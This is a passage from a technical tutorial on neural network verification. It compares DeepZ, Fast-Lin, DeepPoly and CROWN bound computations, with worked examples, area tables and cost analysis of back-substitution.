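Most of the individual ranges are no better than Box's, and several are worse. At x7, the upper bound improves from Box's 4 to 3 because the ε2 terms of x5 and x6 cancel, but the lower bound drops from Box's 0 to −1, even though x7 is a sum of two ReLU outputs and can't be negative. In *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification*, Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues (2022) present a version of the ReLU step that combines a zonotope with separate interval bounds. They describe the improvement as very minor when the bounds come from plain interval analysis.

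### Smallest area is a heuristic

The true minimum of x11 − x12 is 1, and the slope at x9 causes the entire gap between it and the computed bound of 0.25. The difference x11 − x12 equals x9 + 1, the lower line at x9 is λ·x7, and x7 can be as low as −1 in the zonotope, so the lower bound is 1 − λ for any slope λ the verifier picks. The minimum-area slope of 3/4 gives 0.25. Slope 0 gives exactly 1, although its band has four times the area. Slope 1 would give 0, and the proof would fail because x11 must be strictly greater than x12.

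So the best slope depends on the property, which the area of a single neuron's band does not take into account. *Certifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, a student project from a course taught by DeepZ co-inventor Martin Vechev, treats the slopes as parameters and adjusts them by gradient descent to try to make the proof succeed. The results stay sound because every slope between 0 and 1 is sound.

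DeepZ can also do worse than a well-chosen AI2 cut. In the one-layer example from the last section, the input of the first ReLU is 0.5·ε1 + ε2 − 0.5·ε3, which lies in [−2, 2]. DeepZ's rule turns it into 0.5 + 0.25·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 − 0.25·ε3 + 0.5·ε4. Subtracting this from the second output, 2 + 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε3, gives a difference with a lower bound of −0.5, so DeepZ cannot prove the property that AI2 proves in that example with a bound of 0. DeepZ's output shape has an area of 5, AI2's has an area of 4, and the exact image has an area of 3.

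That hand-picked cut is weak evidence of how AI2's automatic operations perform on a layer of several hundred neurons. DeepZ was much more precise than AI2 in Singh and colleagues' tests.

### What the new noise symbols cost

Each unstable neuron adds one noise symbol, which later layers carry to the output, so the number of symbols grows by at most the number of ReLUs. For an L∞ ball around an MNIST image, the analysis starts with 784 symbols. If every ReLU in a network with about 3,000 hidden neurons were unstable, the analysis would end with nearly 3,800.

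Most of this computation happens in the affine steps. To compute one neuron of the next layer, the verifier combines the coefficients of every neuron in the current layer, once for each symbol, so doubling the number of symbols doubles the work.

As a result, DeepZ's running time depends on the region as well as the network. A larger ε widens the input range of each neuron, so more ranges contain 0 and more neurons become unstable. Singh and colleagues give this as the reason their measured times rise with ε. On a convolutional MNIST network with 34,688 hidden units, the average time rose from 5 seconds at ε = 0.1 to 17 seconds at ε = 0.3. The hardest properties to prove therefore also take the longest to check, though the time grows far more slowly than Reluplex's.

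### Sigmoid and tanh

Some networks use a smooth S-shaped function instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, eˣ/(1 + eˣ), which rises from 0 to 1, or tanh, which rises from −1 to 1. AI2 could not handle either of them. DeepZ again uses a band between parallel lines, with slope

λ = min(f′(l), f′(u)),

the smaller of the function's two derivatives at the ends of the input range. The lower line passes through (l, f(l)) and the upper line through (u, f(u)).

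This band is sound because the derivative of an S-shaped function first rises and then falls. Over the range [l, u], it is therefore never smaller than at one of the ends. Since f climbs at least as steeply as λ everywhere in the range, the distance between f(x) and λ·x never decreases, and f stays above the line that starts at its left end and below the line that finishes at its right end. The area of the band is (f(u) − f(l) − λ·(u − l))·(u − l), which shrinks as λ grows, so DeepZ takes the largest slope that this argument allows. The output's expression is

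y = λ·x + μ1 + μ2·ε_new, with

μ1 = ½·(f(u) + f(l) − λ·(u + l)) and μ2 = ½·(f(u) − f(l) − λ·(u − l)).

The DeepZ paper omits the outer brackets in the formula for μ2, but they are needed because μ2 is half the height of the band. For a sigmoid with input in [−1, 3], the derivatives at the ends are about 0.197 and 0.045, so λ is 0.045, μ1 is 0.566 and μ2 is 0.251.

Singh and colleagues prove that this band has the smallest area among bands that keep the output in [f(l), f(u)], but a band without this restriction can be much smaller on wide ranges. For a sigmoid on [−3, 3], DeepZ's band is 0.63 high. A band parallel to the straight line between the two end points is only 0.18 high, but it allows outputs up to 1.04, while a sigmoid's outputs are always below 1. The ReLU rule does not impose this restriction, which would force the slope to be 0 and reduce the rule to the interval [0, u].

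Sigmoid and tanh neurons have no stable case, so each one adds a noise symbol unless its input range is a single number. As a result, the number of symbols and the running time hardly depend on ε.

### Fast-Lin: the same bounds, computed backwards

Earlier in 2018, Weng, Zhang and colleagues presented the verifier Fast-Lin in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*. It encloses each unstable ReLU between the lines λ·x and λ·(x − l), with λ = u/(u − l). This is the same band as DeepZ's, since −λ·l = 2·μ. Weng and colleagues chose parallel lines because they make the computation efficient, and did not derive them from an area criterion.

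DeepZ carries an expression for every neuron forwards from the input, while Fast-Lin works backwards from the quantity to be bounded, replacing each ReLU with one of its two bounding lines. For a lower bound, it uses the lower line where the ReLU's output has a positive weight and the upper line where the weight is negative.

In the running example, x11 − x12 is x9 + 1, and replacing x9 with its lower line gives 0.75·x7 + 1. Since x7 is x5 + x6 and both terms have positive weights, replacing them with their lower lines, 0.5·x3 and 0.5·x4, gives 0.375·(x3 + x4) + 1, or 0.75·x1 + 1. The pixel x1 is at least −1, so the lower bound is 0.25, the same as DeepZ's.

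This agreement between DeepZ and Fast-Lin holds for every fully connected ReLU network. Let a be the weight with which an unstable neuron's output reaches the quantity that the verifier is bounding. For a lower bound, Fast-Lin adds 0 to the constant term if a is positive, because the lower line has no constant, and 2·a·μ if a is negative. In DeepZ, the same neuron contributes a·μ + a·μ·ε_new, whose smallest value is a·μ − |a|·μ. That is also 0 for a positive a and 2·a·μ for a negative one.

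The weight a is the same in both methods because the two lines are parallel. Fast-Lin multiplies by the same λ whichever line it picks, so the choice affects only the constant. Its final pixel coefficients also match those in DeepZ's expression.

The argument depends on both methods using the same l and u for each neuron. They do in the first layer, where both compute the exact range. Their bands for that layer are therefore identical, so the ranges for the second layer agree, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. The ranges can differ only because of rounding, since DeepZ stores each coefficient as an interval that covers rounding errors and Fast-Lin does not.

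Both methods must also subtract the outputs in the same way. Weng and colleagues first bound the two outputs separately and compare the results. In the running example, this would give −0.25 − 2 = −2.25, and the proof would fail. They then suggest building the subtraction into the last layer's weights, which gives the bound of 0.25.

The same calculation explains why the final interval for x11 − x12, [0.25, 4], is 3.75 wide. The pixel x1 contributes 1.5, and the bands at x5, x6 and x9 contribute 0.75 each, which is the band's height times the weight with which it reaches the output. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (2022) proves that, for parallel lines, the sum of the bands' contributions also limits how far the lower bound can fall below the true minimum. In the running example, this limit is 2.25 and the actual shortfall is 0.75.

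Eric Wong and Zico Kolter derived the same bounds in a third way, by treating verification as an optimization problem and solving its dual. Weng and colleagues noticed that their layer-by-layer procedure matches Wong and Kolter's for a particular choice of dual variables. Jordan and colleagues later proved that the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope at each layer is exactly the Wong–Kolter bound. Unlike this box, the zonotope also captures how the neurons in the layer depend on each other, and Jordan and colleagues use these dependencies to get tighter bounds than any of these methods.

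The methods differ in speed. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, point out that the backward method takes time quadratic in the number of layers, because it needs the ranges of every earlier layer and computes each layer's ranges with a separate pass back to the input. DeepZ makes a single forward pass, but each unstable neuron adds a symbol to its expressions, so it also takes quadratic time if every neuron is unstable. It saves time when many neurons are stable, and in Singh and colleagues' comparison it was up to 2.5 times faster than Fast-Lin.

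The two directions match only because the lines are parallel. Suppose the upper line at x9 kept slope 3/4 but the lower line had slope 0, which gave the exact minimum above. Fast-Lin's backward procedure could still pick the right line for each sign, but the weights it carried back would then depend on that choice. A zonotope has one expression per neuron, with one coefficient for each symbol, so it cannot represent both slopes.

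## DeepPoly: one lower and one upper linear bound per neuron

DeepPoly bounds each neuron's value with two linear expressions, one from below and one from above, so the two lines around a ReLU can have different slopes. The expressions are written in terms of earlier neurons and use no noise symbols.

### The domain

Number the variables in the order in which the network computes them, as in the running example, where x1 and x2 are the pixels and x12 is the last output. For each variable xi, DeepPoly stores a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound, each of the form v + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + …, which may only use variables with a smaller number than i. It also stores two plain numbers, li and ui. These are the entries for one pixel, one affine step and one ReLU of the running example:

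| Variable | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x3 | x1 + x2 | x1 + x2 | −2 | 2 |
| x5 | 0 | 0.5·x3 + 1 | 0 | 2 |

A pixel's bounds are constants. For an affine neuron, DeepPoly uses the neuron's own formula as both bounds, so the affine step is exact, as it is for zonotopes. DeepPoly has to approximate only the activation functions.

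The concretization of a DeepPoly element is the set of all points (x1, …, xn) that satisfy every linear bound. The numbers l and u are not part of this definition, but they must enclose the concretization, so that li ≤ xi ≤ ui at every point in it. Singh and colleagues call this requirement the domain invariant, and every rule in DeepPoly has to preserve it.

The invariant makes the activation rules fast. A ReLU rule needs the range of its input, which it reads from the stored bounds l and u in constant time. Without them, the verifier would have to search for the extreme values that all the linear bounds together permit. DeepZ's rule, by comparison, has to go through every noise symbol. DeepPoly does the work of computing l and u in the affine steps, where it repeatedly substitutes the linear bounds of earlier neurons until only the input variables remain.

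With n variables, DeepPoly has at most 2n linear constraints, 24 in the running example. A general polyhedron can have any number of constraints, each relating any group of neurons. For instance, it could include x5 + x6 ≤ 2, which is true in the running example but which DeepPoly's rules never produce because they treat each neuron separately. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) therefore calls DeepPoly a "sub-polyhedral" domain. If every linear bound were a constant, the domain would reduce to boxes.

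### The ReLU rule

Let y = max(0, x), with x in [l, u]. If u ≤ 0, both linear bounds for y are 0, and if l ≥ 0, both are x. These cases are exact. If l < 0 < u, DeepPoly uses the chord, the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), as the upper bound:

y ≤ u·(x − l)/(u − l).

The chord from (l, 0) to (u, u) is the tightest linear upper bound at every point of the range. Any linear upper bound must be at least 0 at x = l and at least u at x = u, so it can't go below the chord in between.

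There is no single best lower bound. The bound y ≥ 0 is exact for negative inputs and y ≥ x is exact for positive ones. Any line y ≥ λ·x with λ between 0 and 1 is also valid. The proof that both bounds are sound takes two lines:

- If x < 0, then λ·x ≤ 0 = y, and the chord is at least 0 because x ≥ l.
- If x ≥ 0, then λ·x ≤ x = y, and the chord exceeds x by −l·(u − x)/(u − l), which is at least 0.

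To choose λ, DeepPoly minimizes the area between the two lines. The vertical gap between the chord and λ·x is −λ·l at the left end and (1 − λ)·u at the right end, and it changes linearly in between. The area is therefore the width times the average of the two gaps:

½·(u − l)·(u − λ·(u + l)).

This is a linear function of λ, so its minimum over [0, 1] is at one of the ends. Slope 0 gives ½·u·(u − l) and slope 1 gives ½·(−l)·(u − l). DeepPoly takes slope 0 if u ≤ −l and slope 1 otherwise, so the lower bound matches the inactive side of ReLU when at least half of the input range is negative, and the active side otherwise.

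Either way, the resulting shape is a triangle. A triangle isn't symmetric about any centre, so no zonotope can represent it.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) arrived at nearly the same rule in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Their verifier, CROWN, works backwards like Fast-Lin and uses the same chord as the upper line, but it chooses a lower slope of 0 or 1 by area. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN proved an L∞ radius that was on average 21% larger than Fast-Lin's, and on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network the radius was 26% larger. Since both methods use the same upper line, the lower slope accounts for the whole gain. Fast-Lin's bounds are the same as DeepZ's, so the comparison also shows how much precision a zonotope loses by having to use parallel lines.

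### Why the numeric lower bound is λ·l

After an unstable ReLU, DeepPoly sets the numeric bounds of y to λ·l and u. When the slope λ is 1, the numeric lower bound is l, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number. The lower linear bound is then only y ≥ x, so the concretization contains points where y is as low as l. A numeric lower bound of 0 would exclude those points and break the invariant that the numeric bounds contain the concretization.

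Suppose that x lies in [−1, 3], so that DeepPoly uses slope 1, and that the next layer computes z = y and then w = max(0, z). The point x = y = z = −1 satisfies all the linear bounds. If the verifier had recorded 0 as the lower bound of y, it could conclude that z is never negative, treat the next ReLU as stable and set w = z. But at x = y = z = −1, the ReLU outputs 0, while w = z gives −1. The layer-by-layer soundness proof would therefore fail, even though no real input produces this point.

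Here 0 is a true lower bound on y for every real input, so the verifier would not output anything false. The problem comes from defining the concretization by the linear bounds alone. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) instead defines DeepPoly so that a neuron must satisfy both its linear and its numeric bounds. Under the 2019 invariant, the two definitions describe the same set, because the numeric bounds exclude no points that the linear bounds allow. But if the numeric bounds count as constraints, a verifier can soundly record 0.

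### Why DeepPoly keeps only one lower bound

Keeping both y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x would give the triangle relaxation, the smallest convex shape around the ReLU, but the number of bounds grows when the next layer combines them. In the running example, x5 would have the lower bounds 0 and x3, and x6 would have 0 and x4. Since x7 = x5 + x6, adding either bound for x5 to either bound for x6 gives four lower bounds for x7: 0, x3, x4 and x3 + x4. Each is the largest of the four for some signs of x3 and x4, so none is redundant.

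A lower bound on a weighted sum uses the lower bounds of the neurons with positive coefficients and the upper bounds of those with negative ones. An upper bound uses the opposite bounds. If every neuron has two lower bounds and one upper bound, a sum with p positive and n negative coefficients has up to 2ᵖ lower bounds and up to 2ⁿ upper bounds. A neuron with 100 positive and 100 negative weights could have about 10³⁰ of each. Stable neurons don't add to the exponent, because their two lower bounds coincide.

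This is the count after a single layer. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) notes that the number of constraints on one neuron can also grow exponentially with network depth. A linear programming solver can work with both lower bounds without listing every combination, but it takes far longer. DeepPoly avoids this growth by giving each neuron one lower and one upper linear bound.

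### Comparing the areas

The table gives the area of each method's shape around an unstable ReLU, first as a formula and then for three input ranges.

| Input range | Triangle relaxation | DeepPoly | DeepZ | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [l, u] | −u·l/2 | ½·min(u, −l)·(u − l) | −u·l | u·(u − l) |
| [−1, 3] | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| [−2, 2] | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| [−1, 9] | 4.5 | 5 | 9 | 90 |

DeepPoly's area is never larger than DeepZ's. Both use the chord as the upper line, and DeepZ's lower line is λ·x with λ = u/(u − l), which lies between 0 and 1. Substituting this λ into DeepPoly's area formula gives −u·l, the area of DeepZ's band. DeepPoly uses the λ in [0, 1] that gives the smallest area, so its area is at most −u·l.

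The DeepPoly and DeepZ areas are equal only if u = −l. The area is linear in λ, and DeepZ's slope is strictly between 0 and 1, so that slope can minimize the area only if the area is constant in λ, which happens exactly when u + l = 0. The more lopsided the range is around zero, the closer DeepPoly gets to the triangle relaxation.

DeepPoly's ReLU approximation can have a smaller area than DeepZ's without lying inside it. For the input range [−1, 3], DeepPoly's lower line is x and DeepZ's is 0.75·x, so DeepPoly's line is closer to the ReLU for positive inputs but further away for negative ones. The lowest possible output is therefore −1 with DeepPoly, −0.75 with DeepZ and 0 with Box. DeepPoly has the smallest area of the three but the widest output range, and on some networks DeepZ gives tighter final bounds.

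### Choosing slopes by area

When u = −l, every slope gives the same area. DeepPoly breaks the tie with slope 0, and CROWN uses slope 1. Baader and colleagues call the two methods mathematically identical, which is true for ReLU networks except at these ties.

The running example has such ties, since x3 and x4 both range over [−2, 2]. With slope 0, x5 and x6 are at least 0, so x7 = x5 + x6 is too. The ReLU after x7 is then stable, and its abstraction is exact. With slope 1, the lower bounds are x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4, which give only x7 ≥ 2·x1 ≥ −2. The upper bound of x7 is 3, so the area rule picks slope 1 for x9 as well. The lower bound on x11 − x12 = x9 + 1 is then −1, and the proof fails. DeepPoly chooses slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 1, the true minimum.

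Slope 1 is sometimes better than slope 0. For max(0, x) − x with x in [−1, 1], slope 1 gives a lower bound of 0, which is the exact minimum, while slope 0 gives −1.

Even without ties, choosing the smallest area does not always give the tightest bounds, as happened with DeepZ at x9. A network can compute the absolute value |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). If x lies in [−1, 3], the left ReLU has input range [−1, 3], and DeepPoly bounds it below by x. The right ReLU has input range [−3, 1], and DeepPoly bounds it below by 0. The lower bound on the sum is therefore x, which can be −1, although |x| is never negative. Using slope 0 for both ReLUs gives the exact minimum of 0, as does using slope 1 for both, because x and −x cancel.

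Baader and colleagues study these two fixed choices, always 0 or always 1. They prove that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by some ReLU network whose output range is exact under either choice, on every interval. With boxes, no network that computes |x| has this property. In the network above, the intervals [0, 3] and [0, 1] add up to an upper bound of 4, while the two chords add up to 0.5·x + 1.5, which gives the correct maximum of 3.

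A verifier can also tune the slopes by gradient descent, as the student project mentioned earlier does for DeepZ. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) describes how α-CROWN, a later version of CROWN, does this. α-CROWN starts with a slope for each unstable ReLU, computes the output bound, and adjusts all the slopes to tighten that bound, moving any slope that leaves [0, 1] back into that range. DeepPoly is the special case with no adjustment steps and every starting slope at 0 or 1. Each adjustment step requires recomputing the bounds of the whole network, so the running time grows with the number of steps.

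### Sigmoid and tanh

For an S-shaped function g, DeepPoly uses either the slope of the chord between (l, g(l)) and (u, g(u)) or the slope t = min(g′(l), g′(u)), which DeepZ uses for its band. The slope of each bound depends on where the input range lies relative to 0, because the sigmoid and tanh are convex for negative inputs and concave for positive ones.

| Input range | Linear lower bound | Linear upper bound |
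|---|---|---|
| l > 0 | chord | g(u) + t·(x − u) |
| u ≤ 0 | g(l) + t·(x − l) | chord |
| l ≤ 0 < u | g(l) + t·(x − l) | g(u) + t·(x − u) |

For positive inputs, the curve is concave and lies above its chord, so the chord is a sound lower bound. For negative inputs, the curve is convex and the chord is a sound upper bound. The lines of slope t are sound for the same reason as in DeepZ.

The numeric bounds are g(l) and g(u). The DeepPoly paper's proof of the invariant for this rule assumes y = g(x), but some points in the shape don't satisfy that equation. The invariant still holds because both lines rise from left to right, the lower one starts at g(l), and the upper one ends at g(u).

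If the range lies on one side of 0, DeepPoly's shape has half the area of DeepZ's, because its two lines meet at one end of the range and are as far apart as DeepZ's parallel lines at the other. For a sigmoid with input in [1, 3], the area is about 0.13 for DeepPoly and 0.26 for DeepZ. If the range crosses 0, both of DeepPoly's lines have slope t, and its shape is the same as DeepZ's.

CROWN does better on ranges that cross 0. Its upper line starts at (l, g(l)) and touches the curve to the right of 0, and its lower line ends at (u, g(u)) and touches the curve to the left of 0. CROWN finds the touching points by binary search because they have no simple formula. For a sigmoid on [−3, 3], CROWN's two lines are about 0.13 apart, against 0.63 for the band that DeepPoly shares with DeepZ. But CROWN's lines allow outputs from about −0.08 to 1.08, while DeepPoly's stay within [g(l), g(u)].

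### Max pooling

Let y be the largest of several inputs xj, each with its own range [lj, uj]. If the lower bound of one input is above the upper bounds of all the others, that input is always the maximum, and DeepPoly sets y equal to it. Otherwise, DeepPoly picks the input xk with the largest lower bound and uses

xk ≤ y ≤ the largest uj.

The lower bound is sound because the maximum is at least as large as any input. The numeric bounds are lk and the largest uj.

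The max pooling rule discards more information than any other DeepPoly activation rule. Its upper bound is a constant, and its lower bound depends on only one input. The ReLU rule can also have a constant lower bound, but its upper bound always depends on x. Applying the max pooling rule to a ReLU, which is the maximum of 0 and x, gives 0 ≤ y ≤ u, the same rectangle as Box. For the input range [−1, 3], this rectangle has area 12, while the shape from the ReLU rule has area 2.

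Suppose a block has output y and two inputs, x1 in [0, 5] and x2 in [1, 3]. DeepPoly's bounds are y ≥ x2 and y ≤ 5. If a later layer computes y − x1, the upper bound is 5, reached at x1 = 0. But when x1 is 0, y equals x2, which is at most 3, so the true maximum is 3.

Later work replaced the constant with a linear expression. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) bounds y from above by

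v + (u1 − v)/(u1 − l1)·(x1 − l1),

where x1 is the input with the largest upper bound u1, and v is the second-largest upper bound. In the example, this gives y ≤ 3 + 0.4·x1, so y − x1 is at most 3, which is exact. If the only other input is the constant 0, then v = 0 and the formula becomes the ReLU chord.

The lower bound can change too. *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* (2022) uses the input whose range has the largest midpoint. In the example, that is x1, with midpoint 2.5, whereas DeepPoly uses x2 because x2 has the larger lower bound, 1.

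The loss matters more when pooling covers more inputs. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (2021) covers networks that classify sets of points in space and take the maximum over thousands of values. It attributes "significant precision loss" to DeepPoly's constant upper bound and derives a linear one from the convex hull of the cases in which each input is the largest. The new bound isn't provably tighter in every case. In 2022, *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* still reported no agreed standard relaxation for the maximum.

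## Back-substitution: how DeepPoly computes its bounds and what that costs

DeepPoly's ReLU rule depends on the numeric range [l, u] of its input, and the wider that range is, the looser the rule. To keep the ranges from the affine steps tight, DeepPoly computes them by back-substitution. The verifier replaces each neuron in an expression with one of that neuron's linear bounds, and repeats this until only a number remains.

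### The substitution rule

For a lower bound on a weighted sum, the verifier replaces each neuron that has a positive weight with its linear lower bound, and each neuron that has a negative weight with its linear upper bound. One step thus turns v + Σ wj·xj into

v + Σ ( max(0, wj)·(lower bound of xj) + min(0, wj)·(upper bound of xj) ).

The verifier then collects the terms, so that coefficients of the same variable add up or cancel, before taking the next step. To compute an upper bound, it swaps the roles of the two linear bounds. A pixel's bounds are constants, so the last step leaves a single number.

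Back-substitution always ends because the bounds of xj use only variables with an index smaller than j, so the largest index in the expression falls with every step. It is also sound, because when DeepPoly computes a lower bound, no replacement can raise the expression's value, so an expression that starts equal to the neuron never exceeds it.

In the running example, the upper bound of x7 takes four steps:

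- x7 = x5 + x6
- ≤ (0.5·x3 + 1) + (0.5·x4 + 1) = 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2
- = 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2
- ≤ 3

Adding the numeric upper bounds of x5 and x6 would give 4, and so would stopping one layer further back, at x3 and x4, since each of them can be 2. The improvement comes entirely from the third line, where the x2 terms cancel. x5 and x6 both have the linear lower bound 0, so x7 is at least 0.

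For x8 = x5 − x6, subtracting the lower bound of x6 from the upper bound of x5 gives an upper bound of 0.5·x3 + 1. Substituting for x3 gives 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is at most 2. The same steps give a lower bound of −2. No terms cancel during the substitution, so the range is the same as Box's.

Since x7 is never negative, the next ReLU is stable and x9 equals x7. The range of x8 contains 0, so x10 gets the lower bound 0 and the upper bound 0.5·x8 + 1. The first output is x11 = x9 + x10 + 1. Substituting backward layer by layer gives x11 ≤ x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2 = 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2 ≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4 = x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4, which is at most 5.5. The lower bound of x11 is 1, and x12 lies in [0, 2].

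### Comparing the outputs

These output ranges don't prove the property. Subtracting them puts x11 − x12 in [−1, 5.5], so the lower bound is no better than Box's. Singh and colleagues therefore treat the difference as one more affine neuron, x13 = x11 − x12, and substitute back from there:

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1 = x7 + 1 = x5 + x6 + 1 ≥ 1.

The two x10 terms cancel before the verifier uses either approximate bound on x10. For the upper bound, x5 + x6 + 1 is at most x1 + 3, which is at most 4, so the difference lies in [1, 4]. The proof succeeds because the lower bound, 1, is positive. A classifier with r labels needs r − 1 such differences, one between the expected label's score and each other label's score, and the verifier proves robustness if all their lower bounds are positive.

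This table compares all the methods on the running example. The last row changes the bias of x11 from 1 to 0.5.

| Quantity | Box | DeepZ | DeepPoly | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x7 | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 3] | [0, 3] | [0, 2] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| x11 | [1, 7] | [−0.25, 5.5] | [1, 5.5] | [1, 5] |
| x11 − x12 | [−1, 7] | [0.25, 4] | [1, 4] | [1, 3] |
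| x11 − x12, bias 0.5 | [−1.5, 6.5] | [−0.25, 3.5] | [0.5, 3.5] | [0.5, 2.5] |

DeepZ and DeepPoly both prove the property with the original bias. The property still holds with the smaller bias, because the difference is x9 + 0.5 and x9 is never negative. DeepPoly proves this with the exact lower bound of 0.5, but DeepZ fails because its zonotope allows x9 to be −0.75. The two methods have the same upper bounds because both use the chord as the upper line of a ReLU.

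### Where the remaining error comes from

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes back-substitution as a greedy method that approximately solves a linear program, which finds the smallest or largest value a neuron can take under all the stored bounds. For DeepPoly's own linear bounds, the greedy answer is exact. The bounds on a layer's neurons depend only on earlier layers, so for any fixed values of the earlier layers, each neuron can take the value of its lower or upper bound regardless of the other neurons in its layer. Choosing the worse bound for each neuron therefore gives the worst total. This choice is always possible because the domain invariant guarantees that the lower line is never above the upper line at any reachable point.

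All the looseness therefore comes from the linear bounds on the ReLUs. DeepPoly's upper bound of 4 for x11 − x12 exceeds the true maximum of 3 because, when x1 = 1, the linear upper bounds on x5 and x6 add up to 1 more than the true value of x5 + x6.

Numeric bounds can improve the result only if they come from another source, such as interval analysis. Müller and colleagues evaluate the expression with numeric bounds at every layer during back-substitution and keep the best value, whereas Singh and colleagues keep only the last. On the |x| network from the last section, DeepPoly's linear bounds give a lower bound of −1. If the verifier also uses interval analysis to record that each ReLU's output is at least 0, evaluating the sum at the ReLU outputs gives the exact minimum, 0.

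### The cost

In a network with L layers of n neurons, the verifier substitutes back through an affine layer by replacing each of n neurons with an expression of n terms, which takes n² multiplications. A ReLU layer takes only about n, because each ReLU bound contains a single variable. Bounding one neuron in the last layer therefore takes about n²·L multiplications.

DeepPoly runs back-substitution for every neuron in every layer, since each ReLU rule needs its input's range. Layer ℓ requires n back-substitutions through about ℓ layers, or n³·ℓ multiplications. Summed over all layers, this is about n³·L²/2 multiplications for the lower bounds and the same for the upper bounds, so n³·L² in total. Doubling the width multiplies this total by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four.

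Running the network once takes n²·L multiplications, so the whole DeepPoly analysis takes about as much computation as running the network n·L times, or once per neuron. For six layers of 500 neurons, that is about 3,000 runs, compared with two for Box.

DeepPoly starts a back-substitution pass from every hidden neuron as well as from the output, and the hidden layers usually contain far more neurons than the output. This explains why two descriptions of the method seem to conflict. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a verifier that descends from CROWN, calls backward bound propagation lightweight and compares its running time to that of a gradient pass, the computation used to train a network. That comparison is for a single pass from the output. Müller and colleagues say DeepPoly's back-substitution takes more computation than computing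 gradients.

In the worst case, where every neuron is unstable, carrying noise symbols forwards, as DeepZ does, takes the same order of computation as back-substitution. An affine step takes n²·p multiplications for p symbols, and in this case p grows by n at each layer.

DeepZ gets faster as more neurons are stable, whereas the 2019 version of DeepPoly performed full back-substitution for every ReLU input, whether or not the ReLU turned out to be stable. Singh and colleagues found DeepPoly slower than DeepZ on convolutional networks, where each neuron depends on a small patch of the previous layer. They explain that the zonotope representation makes better use of this sparsity.

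Back-substitution for a neuron uses only bounds from earlier layers, so the verifier can process a whole layer in parallel.

### Stopping early

Singh and colleagues point out two ways to trade precision for speed. The verifier can stop each substitution after a few layers and insert the numeric bounds stored there, or it can substitute back fully for some neurons and use numeric bounds for the rest. Both are sound because the numeric bounds contain every value the neurons can take. If each pass covers at most k layers, the total cost falls from about n³·L² to about n³·L·k, which grows linearly with depth.

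In the running example, the proof still works if back-substitution stops early. With numeric bounds in all hidden layers, x9 would lie in [0, 4] instead of [0, 3], but substituting back from x11 − x12 to x9 + 1 would still give a lower bound of 1.

CROWN-IBP, the extreme version of this idea, uses interval analysis for all hidden layers and makes a backward pass only from the outputs. Müller and colleagues compared it with full back-substitution on three normally trained networks, using L∞ balls around every correctly classified image in the test sets. Full back-substitution proved 20,695 of the 25,352 properties. CROWN-IBP took less than a third of a millisecond per image but proved none of them.

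The loss depends heavily on how the network was trained. On an MNIST network trained partly with CROWN-IBP itself, the two methods proved 9,332 and 9,338 of 9,820 properties. This kind of training adjusts the weights until the bounds that are quick to compute are tight, so a verifier with better bounds can prove few additional properties.

*BaB-ND* (2024) uses the same control to plan a robot's movements with a neural network that predicts their effects. It stops the backward pass at certain nodes, for instance the last ReLU layer, and inserts numeric bounds there.

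### CROWN: the same bounds from another direction

Zhang and colleagues developed CROWN from work on linear bounds for networks, such as Fast-Lin, rather than from abstract interpretation. They published it in late 2018, shortly before the DeepPoly paper appeared in January 2019. They state one formula for the bounds of a whole network and prove it by working backwards from the output, without an abstract domain or abstract transformers.

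To bound a neuron from above, CROWN starts from the row of coefficients that selects this neuron and repeats, for each layer k from last to first,

Λ(k−1) = (Λ(k)·W(k)) ⊙ λ(k−1).

Multiplying by the weight matrix W(k) is DeepPoly's substitution through an affine layer, and multiplying entry by entry (⊙) by λ(k−1) is its substitution through a ReLU layer. Each entry of λ(k−1) is the slope of a ReLU's upper line if the coefficient it multiplies is positive or zero, and the slope of its lower line if the coefficient is negative. The constants of the lines are chosen by the same sign rule and added up separately. For a fully connected ReLU network and an L∞ ball, DeepPoly and Zhang and colleagues' method perform the same calculation, apart from ties. Zhang and colleagues also give the same running time, n³ times the square of the number of layers.

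The differences lie around this common core:

| | CROWN | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Lower slope when u = −l | 1 | 0 |
| Input region | any ℓp ball with p ≥ 1 | a separate interval for each pixel |
| Sigmoid and tanh on ranges that cross 0 | two tangent lines | two parallel lines |
| Max pooling | no rule | one neuron below, a constant above |
| Non-linear bounds | optional quadratic bounds | none |
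| Networks tested | fully connected | fully connected and convolutional |

How the tie is broken determines whether the proof succeeds in the running example, but the example's weights are whole numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. In a trained network, a range is almost never exactly symmetric around 0.

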